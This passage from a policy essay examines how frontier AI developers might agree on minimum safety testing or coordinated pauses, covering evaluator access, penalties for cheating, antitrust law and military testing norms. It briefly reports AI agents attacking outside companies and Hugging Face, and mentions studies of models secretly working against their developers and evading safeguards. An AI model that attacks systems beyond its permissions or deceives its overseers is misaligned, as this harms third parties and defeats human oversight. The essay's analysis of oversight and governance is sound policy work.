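The promise not to develop an intolerable model is harder to assess because each company sets its own threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to pause when it lacks a significant lead, which is hard to reconcile with that commitment. Nobody could fine Anthropic for this, and the other signatories had no agreed way to respond.

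#### Toward a common minimum

The White House Accord of September 2026 may produce something closer to a shared standard. Its six signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They met administration officials on December 3 and agreed to deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each is to set up an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and that they committed to "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by January 31, 2027.

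Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia would all work to the same dates. But that wording would let each company set a different minimum. The controls are also meant mainly to monitor how models behave, such as whether they enter computer systems in unexpected ways, so a company could have excellent monitoring and still give its testers only a week before a launch.

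### A pause that binds every developer

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose a stronger agreement, in which one developer's bad test result stops work at the others too. Suppose evaluators test Company A's new model and find that it can help a novice make a biological weapon. The scheme then works as follows:

1. A pauses certain work on the model, such as further training or its release.
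2. The other developers receive notice of the discovery and pause related work.
3. Researchers analyze the dangerous capability and put suitable precautions in place.
4. Each developer resumes only when it meets set safety thresholds.

Each time a model fails a test, both developers have to stop. Developer A therefore has less reason to hide a bad result, because reporting it doesn't let developer B overtake A.

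The word "related" could cause trouble. If B is four months behind and its models can't yet do anything dangerous, B may see no reason to stop. But if B carries on, A loses its lead because it tested properly. If B stops, it is held back by a danger it did not create, and it may have to halt harmless research as well.

A coordinated pause, like the emergency powers Congress is considering, depends on someone finding the danger first, so it needs a minimum testing standard.

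Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme.

| Version | Who finds that a model has failed | Why the other developers pause |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer or its evaluator | Public pressure |
| Pausing agreement | The developer or its evaluator, under agreed conditions | They have promised one another to do so |
| Shared auditor | One auditor that tests every member's models | They have agreed to pause if any member's model fails |
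| Legal requirement | The developer or its evaluator, under tests the law requires | The law obliges them to |

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training after their agents had attacked outside companies. This resembled the voluntary version, because each company chose what to stop and for how long. Fortune (2026) reports that both were said to be working on new and more powerful models at the same time. Public pressure works best after a widely known incident, and there is none when only the developer knows that a model failed a test.

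Under the pausing agreement, members would be bound by a promise rather than pushed by public pressure, but each would still have to trust the others to report their own failures. A shared auditor would largely solve that problem because it would see every result itself. It could also tell B to pause without explaining exactly what A's model had done, though B could probably guess whose model had failed because there are so few leading developers.

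METR has worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might be able to play this part, but the companies' concern for their secrets could prevent it. In October they were discussing whether to bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. METR could send a different team to each company, but if the teams couldn't talk to each other, neither team would know when the other company's model had failed.

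The legal requirement is not really an agreement, because a developer could not refuse to join. Alaga and Schuett think coordinated pausing is promising but see competition law as a major obstacle.

### From pausing to pacing

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to help make it possible to slow AI development in a way outsiders could verify, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. The signatories included OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Amodei. More than 1,300 people eventually signed, according to Fortune.

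Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on his blog thezvi, that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories asked for the means to slow down but didn't say whether or when to use them, which probably made the letter easier to sign. The letter committed no company to anything, but it is good evidence that many people who build these models think their employers can't safely slow down alone.

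Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a more capable swarm of misaligned agents might do. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he does not want to halt training.

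His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment during training as well as afterward. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.
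3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The common standards in the plan's middle step could amount to a floor. Embedded evaluators would make those standards credible by showing each company that its rivals were following them.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on its own. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing and promised to give evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only that "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with the call to slow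 down, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

The two firm promises were therefore about evaluators, who need not slow a company down much. No developer promised to accept a limit on its pace if the others did the same. Such a promise would have been a better test of whether they wanted an agreement.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. A company in the lead might like a rule that preserves the current ranking. This objection applies more strongly to a limit on progress than to a testing minimum, because a company that is behind can run the required tests and still catch up.

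### Have the embedded evaluators started?

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October 2026, six METR employees were working inside Anthropic with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

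Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content. These terms are considerably better than METR's arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol, in which OpenAI had to approve the report.

Anthropic gives other evaluators fewer publication rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after that review.

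OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16, and their terms vary widely:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run only; the scope of a broader review of monitoring is still to be agreed |
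| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI says the assessors will see some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of the research teams and choose which staff they meet. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property.

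In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also on thezvi, Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. None of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is the most important omission for a testing agreement, because Apollo could discover that a model is deceptive, and Transluce that a test is weak, without anyone learning whether OpenAI had run all the tests it promised.

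Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the terms a retreat from Altman's pledge. The published terms support their criticism, although the researchers may hold a grudge. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in a second assessment in early 2027.

### What would hold an agreement together?

If the leading developers agreed on a minimum, each would need a way to learn that another had broken it. An evaluator with access to a company's test records could count the skipped tests, as investigators did for the V-22. METR's access at Anthropic may be good enough for this, but the evaluators at OpenAI have different tasks.

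Rivals would mostly see the evaluator's conclusion without the evidence behind it. When METR reported on the speed of Anthropic's progress in November, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot." He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His reasons are good, but they mean that OpenAI would have to trust METR's judgment of Anthropic.

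That trust depends on the evaluator's independence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules and face possible conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Under an agreement, rival developers could choose each other's evaluators or choose one together.

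#### What cheating would cost

Catching a cheat does little unless a penalty follows. The simplest penalty is for the other companies to stop testing too. In the market worth 100, a company that secretly skips its tests gains 25 in that round. If its rival then stops testing permanently, the cheat loses 5 in every later round, so cheating is profitable unless the two companies expect more than five further rounds. If the cheating stays hidden for two rounds, the gain is 50, and the losses outweigh it only after more than ten later rounds.

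Companies that release a new model every few months might expect many more rounds of competition, in which rivals could retaliate against a company that broke an agreement. But a company that thinks its next model will decide the race has little reason to fear retaliation. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game that companies play only once, which weakens their incentive to cooperate. An agreement is therefore most likely to break down when progress is fastest, which may be when the public most needs the tests.

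Giving up testing is also a bad penalty for cheating because it endangers everyone else. A penalty that falls only on the company that cheated would be better. Each member could deposit a large sum and forfeit it if the evaluator found that it had broken the agreement, or the other members could stop sharing security information with that company. Publicity would help too, since a company that had broken a safety promise might lose staff and customers.

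#### What one outsider does to the rest

If Companies A and B agree to test for six months, but Company C refuses and tests for one, C will launch five months before the others, assuming all three finish building their models on the same day. Each month that A and B add to their standard extends C's lead by a month, so C gains more by staying out of a stricter agreement.

If C is four months behind, A and B could test for up to four months longer than C without letting C reach the market first. But they would give up most of their advantage, and either might decide that the agreement wasn't worth it.

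A company outside an agreement can weaken it without ever taking the lead. In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3.2 model with documentation that did not mention tests for dangerous capabilities, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. DeepSeek may have run tests without reporting them, and the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. But the release strengthened the case for American companies to cut corners, and OpenAI's framework already allowed it to adjust its safeguards in response to a careless rival.

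Members could protect themselves with a clause that ends the agreement if an outsider comes too close to overtaking them. The clause would make joining safer, because no member would have to keep its testing commitments while the outsider overtook it. But it would also let the outsider end every member's commitments by catching up.

### How a statute differs

Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, since they also benefit from getting to market early. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces have together made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. If so, drug companies did not have to rely on one another's promises about safety.

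A statute would apply to C as well as to A and B, at least if C sells its models in the country that passed it. A company could not withdraw from it when a rival caught up, and a regulator could demand records that the company would prefer to hide. But Askell and colleagues note that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so countries might compete for them by weakening their rules. An agreement among developers can cover companies in different countries without a treaty, as the Seoul commitments did when a Chinese company signed alongside American ones.

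Companies can also act sooner than Congress, which is why Amodei wants them to set standards together while legislators work, according to a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. But he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," as Mowshowitz quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. In his November essay, Amodei proposes legislation that would include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators.

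The White House Accord leaves open whether its measures will later become law. Congress could then require companies that had refused to join to meet a standard that others had already tried. It would first need to consider whether the standard was high enough, because companies that expect their voluntary minimum to become law have a reason to set it low.

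## Does competition law forbid such agreements?

American competition law, usually called antitrust law, lets rivals cooperate on safety in many ways. But it can forbid them from agreeing to delay or limit their products, and a minimum testing standard may have some of that effect. Two developers can share a newly found security flaw with little legal risk, but a joint promise to stop building models would resemble a cartel's agreement to limit output.

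### Section 1 and its two tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade." Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts read the law as banning only unreasonable restraints and use two main tests to identify them.

Under the per se rule, a court condemns any agreement between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, whatever their reasons. Under the rule of reason, which applies in most antitrust cases, the court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) defines output restrictions broadly, including agreements to limit a product's development or availability as well as the quantity sold. A lawsuit over a testing agreement could therefore depend on whether the judge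 saw the agreement as a safety standard or as a way to hold back products.

Section 1 applies only to agreements. If Company A decides on its own to stop training a model, it breaks no rule, and neither does Company B if it reads about the decision in the news and stops too. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in the summer of 2026 raised little antitrust risk if each company decided separately.

A public promise can later become an agreement. OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own but could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. If the two companies worked out terms, a court could treat the result as an agreement to restrict output.

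The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can all sue, and private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. If customers proved that an unlawful delay had cost them $200 million, the companies would owe $600 million. An administration that supports the agreement can't rule out private suits.

### Can safety justify limiting competition?

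In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an ethics rule that stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defense as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so judges could not decide that it was too dangerous for one industry.

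This is awkward for a testing agreement, because the main argument for one is that competition makes developers cut back on testing, and a developer that argued this in court would be repeating the engineers' defense.

The companies would do better to argue that their agreement improves competition. Customers can't see how long a developer tested its model, so a common standard could help them compare products. A court can weigh that benefit under the rule of reason, but it may be small because the most important tests protect people who aren't customers.

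Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that a court might be more lenient about AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. That distinction is weaker than it looks, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. A more persuasive distinction is that the engineers had banned competitive bidding instead of setting a standard for safe structures. Developers that agreed on a list of tests would still compete on price and model quality.

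#### The exception for professions

Courts sometimes treat professional standards more leniently. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court required a fuller analysis of a dental association's limits on advertising, partly because patients know much less than dentists do.

Cullen O'Keefe argues in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* that a ban on building unsafe AI could qualify for the rule of reason. The ban would have to come from a professional body like the American Medical Association, have no direct effect on prices or output, and correct a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge a professional's work.

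O'Keefe claims only that lawyers could plausibly argue for the milder test, not that the ban would pass it. His conditions would also be hard to meet, because a group of companies such as the Frontier Model Forum is not a professional body, and a ban on building certain models comes close to a direct limit on output. An ethical duty on engineers to run specified tests before approving a release would fit his conditions better, but it would bind a company only if its engineers belonged to the profession and feared expulsion from it.

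### Five agreements, from safest to riskiest

No court appears to have ruled on an AI safety agreement, so the table is a judgment about how American courts would probably respond. It relies on Felstead's analysis for information sharing and pauses, and on analogy for the agreements in between.

| Agreement | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share vulnerability findings | Low | Each company still decides what to sell and when |
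| Develop a common test suite | Low | This is joint research, though it could shut out small rivals |
| Test for a minimum period | Moderate | It sets a safety standard but also delays releases |
| Delay releases together | High | It keeps finished products off the market |
| Pause development together | High | It stops research as well as sales |

#### Sharing findings and tests

Suppose Company A discovers a prompt that gets around its model's safeguards against biological weapons, and tells Company B. B can check its own model for the same flaw, and neither company has given up any freedom to compete. The antitrust risk rises if A adds that its next model fixes the flaw and will launch on March 1, because B then knows when it will face a stronger product. An outside evaluator could tell B about the flaw without revealing the launch date.

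Felstead expects the rule of reason would apply to most joint testing, and the companies would probably win. A common test suite becomes more suspect if it keeps out competitors. If the suite cost $20 million to run and large customers refused to buy any model that hadn't passed it, a small company might have to leave the market. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey of antitrust specialists, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), warns of a "long history" of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

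Companies also can't agree on how to pay for the tests. Felstead gives the example of developers that promise not to undercut one another's prices so they can all afford safety research. That is price fixing, and a court would condemn it whatever they did with the money.

#### A minimum testing period

A minimum testing period is the hardest of the five to classify and the closest to what a testing floor needs. How much it reduces output depends on how much testing delays work on the next model. Suppose a developer releases a model every four months and agrees to add a month of testing. If its engineers can build the next model during testing, it still releases three models a year, each a month later than before. If they can't, each model takes five months and the developer releases an average of 2.4 a year, which an opponent could more easily call a restriction on output.

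Companies could reduce the legal risk by agreeing on a list of tests instead of a fixed testing period, since they would still compete on speed. But only a fixed period removes the reward for rushing, so a list of tests would do less to protect a careful developer.

#### Delays and pauses

If Companies A and B agree not to release their finished models before June, their customers have to keep using older ones. The companies may intend to use the time for testing, but the agreement itself only keeps their products off the market. Courts ordinarily condemn such agreements under the per se rule.

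The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on how the developers arrange it. Felstead sees little risk if each developer decides for itself under public pressure, and a great deal if they sign an agreement to pause. He thinks a scheme in which each developer contracts separately with a shared auditor would be easier to defend. Even then, one developer's failed test would stop work at the others, which a court could see as the developers limiting output together.

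Felstead also observes that features such as firm commitments, notice to rivals, verification and penalties make a pause effective but would help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed. For example, a company that deposited money as security for its promise to test would have trouble denying that it had made the promise.

A pause is not always riskier than a joint delay, because an objective test and an independent auditor at least tie it to a known danger. A bare delay has no such trigger. But a pause can also stop research and may last much longer than a delay.

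Developers might cite *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to college sports because teams can't hold a contest without agreeing on rules. The comparison is weak, since AI developers can build and sell models without agreeing on anything. Even under this milder test, the NCAA lost because the Court found that its limits on televised football harmed competition.

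### Existing routes and their limits

Developers can work together without waiting for a new law. Miller (2026) argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the recent debate suggests. All of these routes suit tests and technical information better than limits on releases.

#### Standards bodies

A standards body could develop a common test suite. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), as Congress amended it in 2004, courts must apply the rule of reason to such a body while it is developing a standard. The body must be open, balance different interests and allow appeals, so a closed group of leading developers probably would not qualify. The amendment protects only the body, not the companies that take part in it. A company can also usually ignore a voluntary standard,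 as Company C would if it wanted to launch first.

#### Joint research

The NCRPA also covers joint research ventures between companies. Courts must judge these under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of their venture pay only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit. In the earlier example, they would owe $200 million instead of $600 million.

The act covers experiments, joint testing and the exchange of research information. Developers could rely on it when they work together to design red-teaming methods or compare ways of measuring dangerous capabilities. But it excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products, and Felstead concludes that the act may not protect a pause. He proposes that Congress add an exception for pauses that respond to specific safety problems, provided the process is transparent, time-limited and open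 to review.

#### Asking the Justice Department first

Under the US Justice Department's business review procedure, companies describe a plan and ask how the department would respond. A favorable letter would make a lawsuit by the department unlikely, but customers, rivals and state attorneys general could still sue. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, considers this route more burdensome for companies than general guidance would be.

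A letter also covers only the plan that the companies described, so developers that revised their tests every few months might need to ask again. A slow reply would be of little use when the leading developers are only months apart. One of the Chamber's experts asked for "prompt (!) responses," which suggests that slow replies are a familiar complaint.

#### The precedent from cybersecurity

In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement on sharing information about cyberattacks. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the agencies said that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They meant sharing technical details, such as an attack's signature or a way to defend against it, not prices, output or business plans.

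Congress went further in 2015 and exempted the exchange of cyber threat information from antitrust law. It set the exemption to expire in 2025, so companies that rely on it need Congress to renew it. Some AI safety findings, such as a way to make a model write malicious code, might already count as cyber threat information. Felstead recommends a separate exemption for AI to remove the doubt.

In May 2025, the Law Reform Institute proposed an exemption from competition law for companies that exchange information or assistance to prevent or reduce the risks of frontier models. The exemption would protect these companies from damages, but the two federal agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. It would not clearly cover a minimum testing period, because a promise to wait is neither information nor assistance.

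### Why a government mandate avoids most of the problem

If a law requires every developer to test for 60 days, Companies A and B can both wait 60 days without speaking to each other. Each is obeying the law, so there is no conspiracy. Felstead therefore calls legislation the cleanest solution, though in June 2026 he thought Congress was unlikely to act soon.

Developers can also campaign for such a law together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid rivals from jointly lobbying the government, even for rules that would hurt their competitors. The employees who signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked for government help in slowing down, which carries much less antitrust risk than an agreement among their employers to slow down.

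A mandate protects companies only for what it requires them to do. If the law required 30 days of testing and the leading developers agreed on 60, their agreement on the extra 30 days would be private, and the mandate would not protect it. They also could not agree to do no more than the legal minimum, because that would remove any competition to be safer.

The White House Accord is voluntary, so it doesn't give companies the legal protection of a mandate. The president's support may make a federal lawsuit less likely, but it doesn't change the Sherman Act. Shared standards for monitoring AI agents would carry little legal risk, but the signatories' regular meetings could create more if the companies began to discuss when to launch their models.

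### How European law differs

Developers that sell in the EU face similar limits. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examine fourteen forms of cooperation between AI companies under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. They conclude that companies can avoid most serious problems by structuring their cooperation carefully.

Article 101(1) prohibits agreements that may affect trade between member states and that have the object or effect of restricting competition. If an agreement restricts competition "by object," the European Commission doesn't have to prove that it did harm. Hua and Belfield's examples of such agreements are those to limit output, pay a rival to delay a launch, or exchange information that reduces uncertainty about what competitors will do. For other agreements, the Commission has to examine the effects.

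EU competition law counts informal understandings between companies as agreements, and companies can break the law even if they never carry out what they agreed. An executive who told a rival "we'll wait if you will" could create a legal problem without signing anything.

Article 101(3) exempts agreements that meet four conditions, and the companies have to prove that they meet all of them. A minimum testing period would face difficulties with each:

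1. **It must improve products or promote technical or economic progress.** Safer models should count, but the companies would need evidence that the additional testing made them safer.
2. **Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit.** Customers would wait longer for new models, while much of the protection would go to people who don't use them.
3. **The restriction must be indispensable.** The companies would have to explain why they could not test for longer on their own.
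4. **Enough competition must remain.** The companies could still compete on price and quality, but the Commission would worry if every leading developer had joined.

Careful developers may find it harder to show that the restriction is indispensable if they have already acted alone. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks without an agreement, so the Commission could ask why it needs one. Anthropic could reply that a longer delay would cost too much unless its rivals waited too, but it would have to prove this, and the evidence so far is thin.

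Article 101(3) resembles the American rule of reason, except that it can in principle exempt even an agreement that restricts competition by object, which favors the companies. Hua and Belfield say that such an exemption is difficult to get in practice. European law also has a counterpart to O'Keefe's argument. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rule for lawyers fell outside Article 101(1) because it was reasonably necessary for the proper practice of the profession. Hua and Belfield caution that the rule had a public-law character, which a private agreement between AI companies would lack.

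The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue for an illegal agreement, compared with 3 percent for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A company could therefore face a larger maximum fine for unlawfully agreeing with others to increase testing than for testing too little. Hua and Belfield point out that a rival that had fallen behind could also complain to the Commission to slow the leaders down.

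The Commission has good reason to be suspicious. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the cartel. AI companies could similarly use meetings about a safety minimum to make sure that none of them did more than the minimum.

### The dispute over an exemption in 2026

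From 2000 until December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, with "safety zones" for agreements that were very unlikely to do harm. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of 20 percent or less. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. An agreement among all the leading AI developers would probably have fallen outside both zones.

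The agencies withdrew the guidelines because they considered them outdated. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner of the FTC and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. In the first half of 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines, and Felstead reports that several submissions included requests to protect cooperation on AI safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) shows that the agencies were still revising the guidelines in July.

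Some senators tried to change the law itself, and earlier in 2026 they secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). In late November, lawmakers still hoped to pass the bill by the end of the year (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*), so the exemption was not yet law.

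The dispute became much more public on September 12, when Dario Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Miller says the waiver would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Amodei wanted a narrow waiver, but PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies worried it would strengthen the largest companies. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" for a coordinated slowdown.

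A waiver can have large effects even if it covers few companies and subjects. How quickly developers improve their models is one of the main things they compete on, so even a waiver limited to that pace would be a major exception to antitrust law.

#### What the officials said

Ferguson was the most hostile. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in September, meaning that the leading companies wanted to keep others out. *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* (Koenig, 2026) reports that Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity. His earlier vote to keep the guidelines suggests that he does not object to all cooperation between rivals. But he has since opened an investigation of several leading AI companies, according to *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (Baker Botts, 2026). The investigation may make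 them reluctant to ask his agency for advice.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, also thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety, but he was more encouraging. He said any leading developer with a concern "would get a meeting" and pointed to the 2014 cybersecurity statement. The department was reportedly considering new guidance on AI safety, but neither agency appears to have issued any by late November.

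Two former Biden administration officials agreed that no exemption was necessary. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said that existing laws deal with dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products.

Kanter's first point is persuasive for shared tests and vulnerability reports. In his second, he assumes that a company can be careful alone and stay competitive, which Amodei disputes. Company A could legally test for six months and still lose its market by doing so. Khan's answer could solve that problem if liability made skipping tests expensive enough, but courts usually act only after somebody has been harmed.

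Outside government, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse." Most experts in the Chamber's November 17 survey took a more moderate view, opposing a formal exemption but seeing value in guidance from the agencies. One preferred guidance because the agencies could easily change or withdraw it as the technology developed. The same expert doubted that agencies could weigh safety against harm to competition at all after the *Professional Engineers* decision. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the panel, so the panel's answers don't show what antitrust specialists in general think.

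#### Would an exemption shelter a cartel?

Competition law could forbid such agreements. If two market leaders had each finished an expensive new model, an exemption would let them agree to wait six months for safety reasons. They would gain from the delay even if neither ran any more tests, because they could keep selling their older models, postpone the cost of serving the new ones and avoid a price war.

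An exemption could guard against this by requiring independent evaluators to confirm that the companies used the time for specified tests. It could also expire unless Congress renewed it, and let the companies test for longer. But writing and funding all these safeguards would take Congress much of the work of writing a mandate, which would also bind companies that refused to join.

Guidance is a better way to address uncertainty about the legally safer kinds of cooperation. The agencies could state that the rule of reason will normally apply to sharing vulnerability findings and developing common tests. This would do very little harm to competition. Guidance would protect a minimum testing period less well, because it can't stop private lawsuits and a court might still call the period a restriction on output. Developers that want a common testing period would be much safer under a statute.

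### Has antitrust law stopped a safety agreement?

There is no well-documented case in which antitrust law stopped AI developers from making a safety agreement. The evidence consists mostly of companies asking for clearer rules and lawyers explaining why a cautious company might hold back.

Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why, in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models but not their unreleased ones. That is possible, but he offers no evidence for it, and the companies also had a competitive reason to keep those from each other.

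Other cooperation went ahead when there was little official guidance. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025, three months after the agencies withdrew their guidelines. OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests of each other's models that August. Neither project limited what the companies could sell, so both carried relatively little legal risk. Legal uncertainty therefore did not prevent all cooperation, but it may have prevented a common testing period or a pause.

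Pauses also seem to face obstacles besides antitrust law. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on developers to stop their largest training runs for six months, and none did. Felstead himself says this was because no company could be confident the others would follow. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Antitrust lawyers might well have advised against a formal agreement, but nobody had yet worked out how to check that every company had stopped.

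The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that the law has no effect, because a company that drops an idea on its lawyers' advice rarely announces it, and the advice is usually confidential. Better evidence about the law's effect would be a draft agreement that two developers negotiated and then abandoned for legal reasons, or testimony from the people involved. An investigator would also need to know whether the developers had agreed on everything else, since a company can cite antitrust law as its reason for refusing a deal it never wanted.

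Developers could test the claim by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter on a proposed agreement to set a specific minimum testing period. If the department objected, they would have an example to take to Congress. If it approved, they could sign the agreement with less fear of a federal lawsuit, though private plaintiffs could still sue.

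## Can rival militaries agree on how to test AI?

Companies that can't lawfully agree on a testing period can ask a legislature to require one. Rival militaries don't have that option, because no authority can impose weapons tests on the United States, China and Russia, inspect the results and punish any country that skips a test. The UN Security Council can bind states, but each of those three can veto its decisions. A minimum testing standard for militaries would therefore have to be a norm that states follow because it suits them.

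### Why a military might test anyway

A military has more reason to test than a company whose model mostly endangers strangers, because the military uses the weapons it buys and suffers when they fail. For example, a hypothetical army could field a fleet of drones now, with a 60 percent chance that they will work in battle, or test them for six more months and raise the chance to 90 percent. The army expects one war in the next ten years, equally likely to come at any time, so there is a 5 percent chance that it comes during the extra six months, when the army would have no drones. Testing is still the better choice, because it gives the army about an 86 percent chance (95 percent of 90 percent) of having working drones when the war comes, compared with 60 percent if it fields them now.

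Skipping the tests becomes the better choice only when the chance of war within six months is above one in three. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre reach a similar conclusion without numbers in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They see little downside to thorough testing in peacetime but think the pressure to rush is highest just before and during a war. In the Second World War, for example, Germany diverted money from proven technologies to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured before the war ended. A testing norm would therefore be weakest in a crisis, when an accident could do the most harm.

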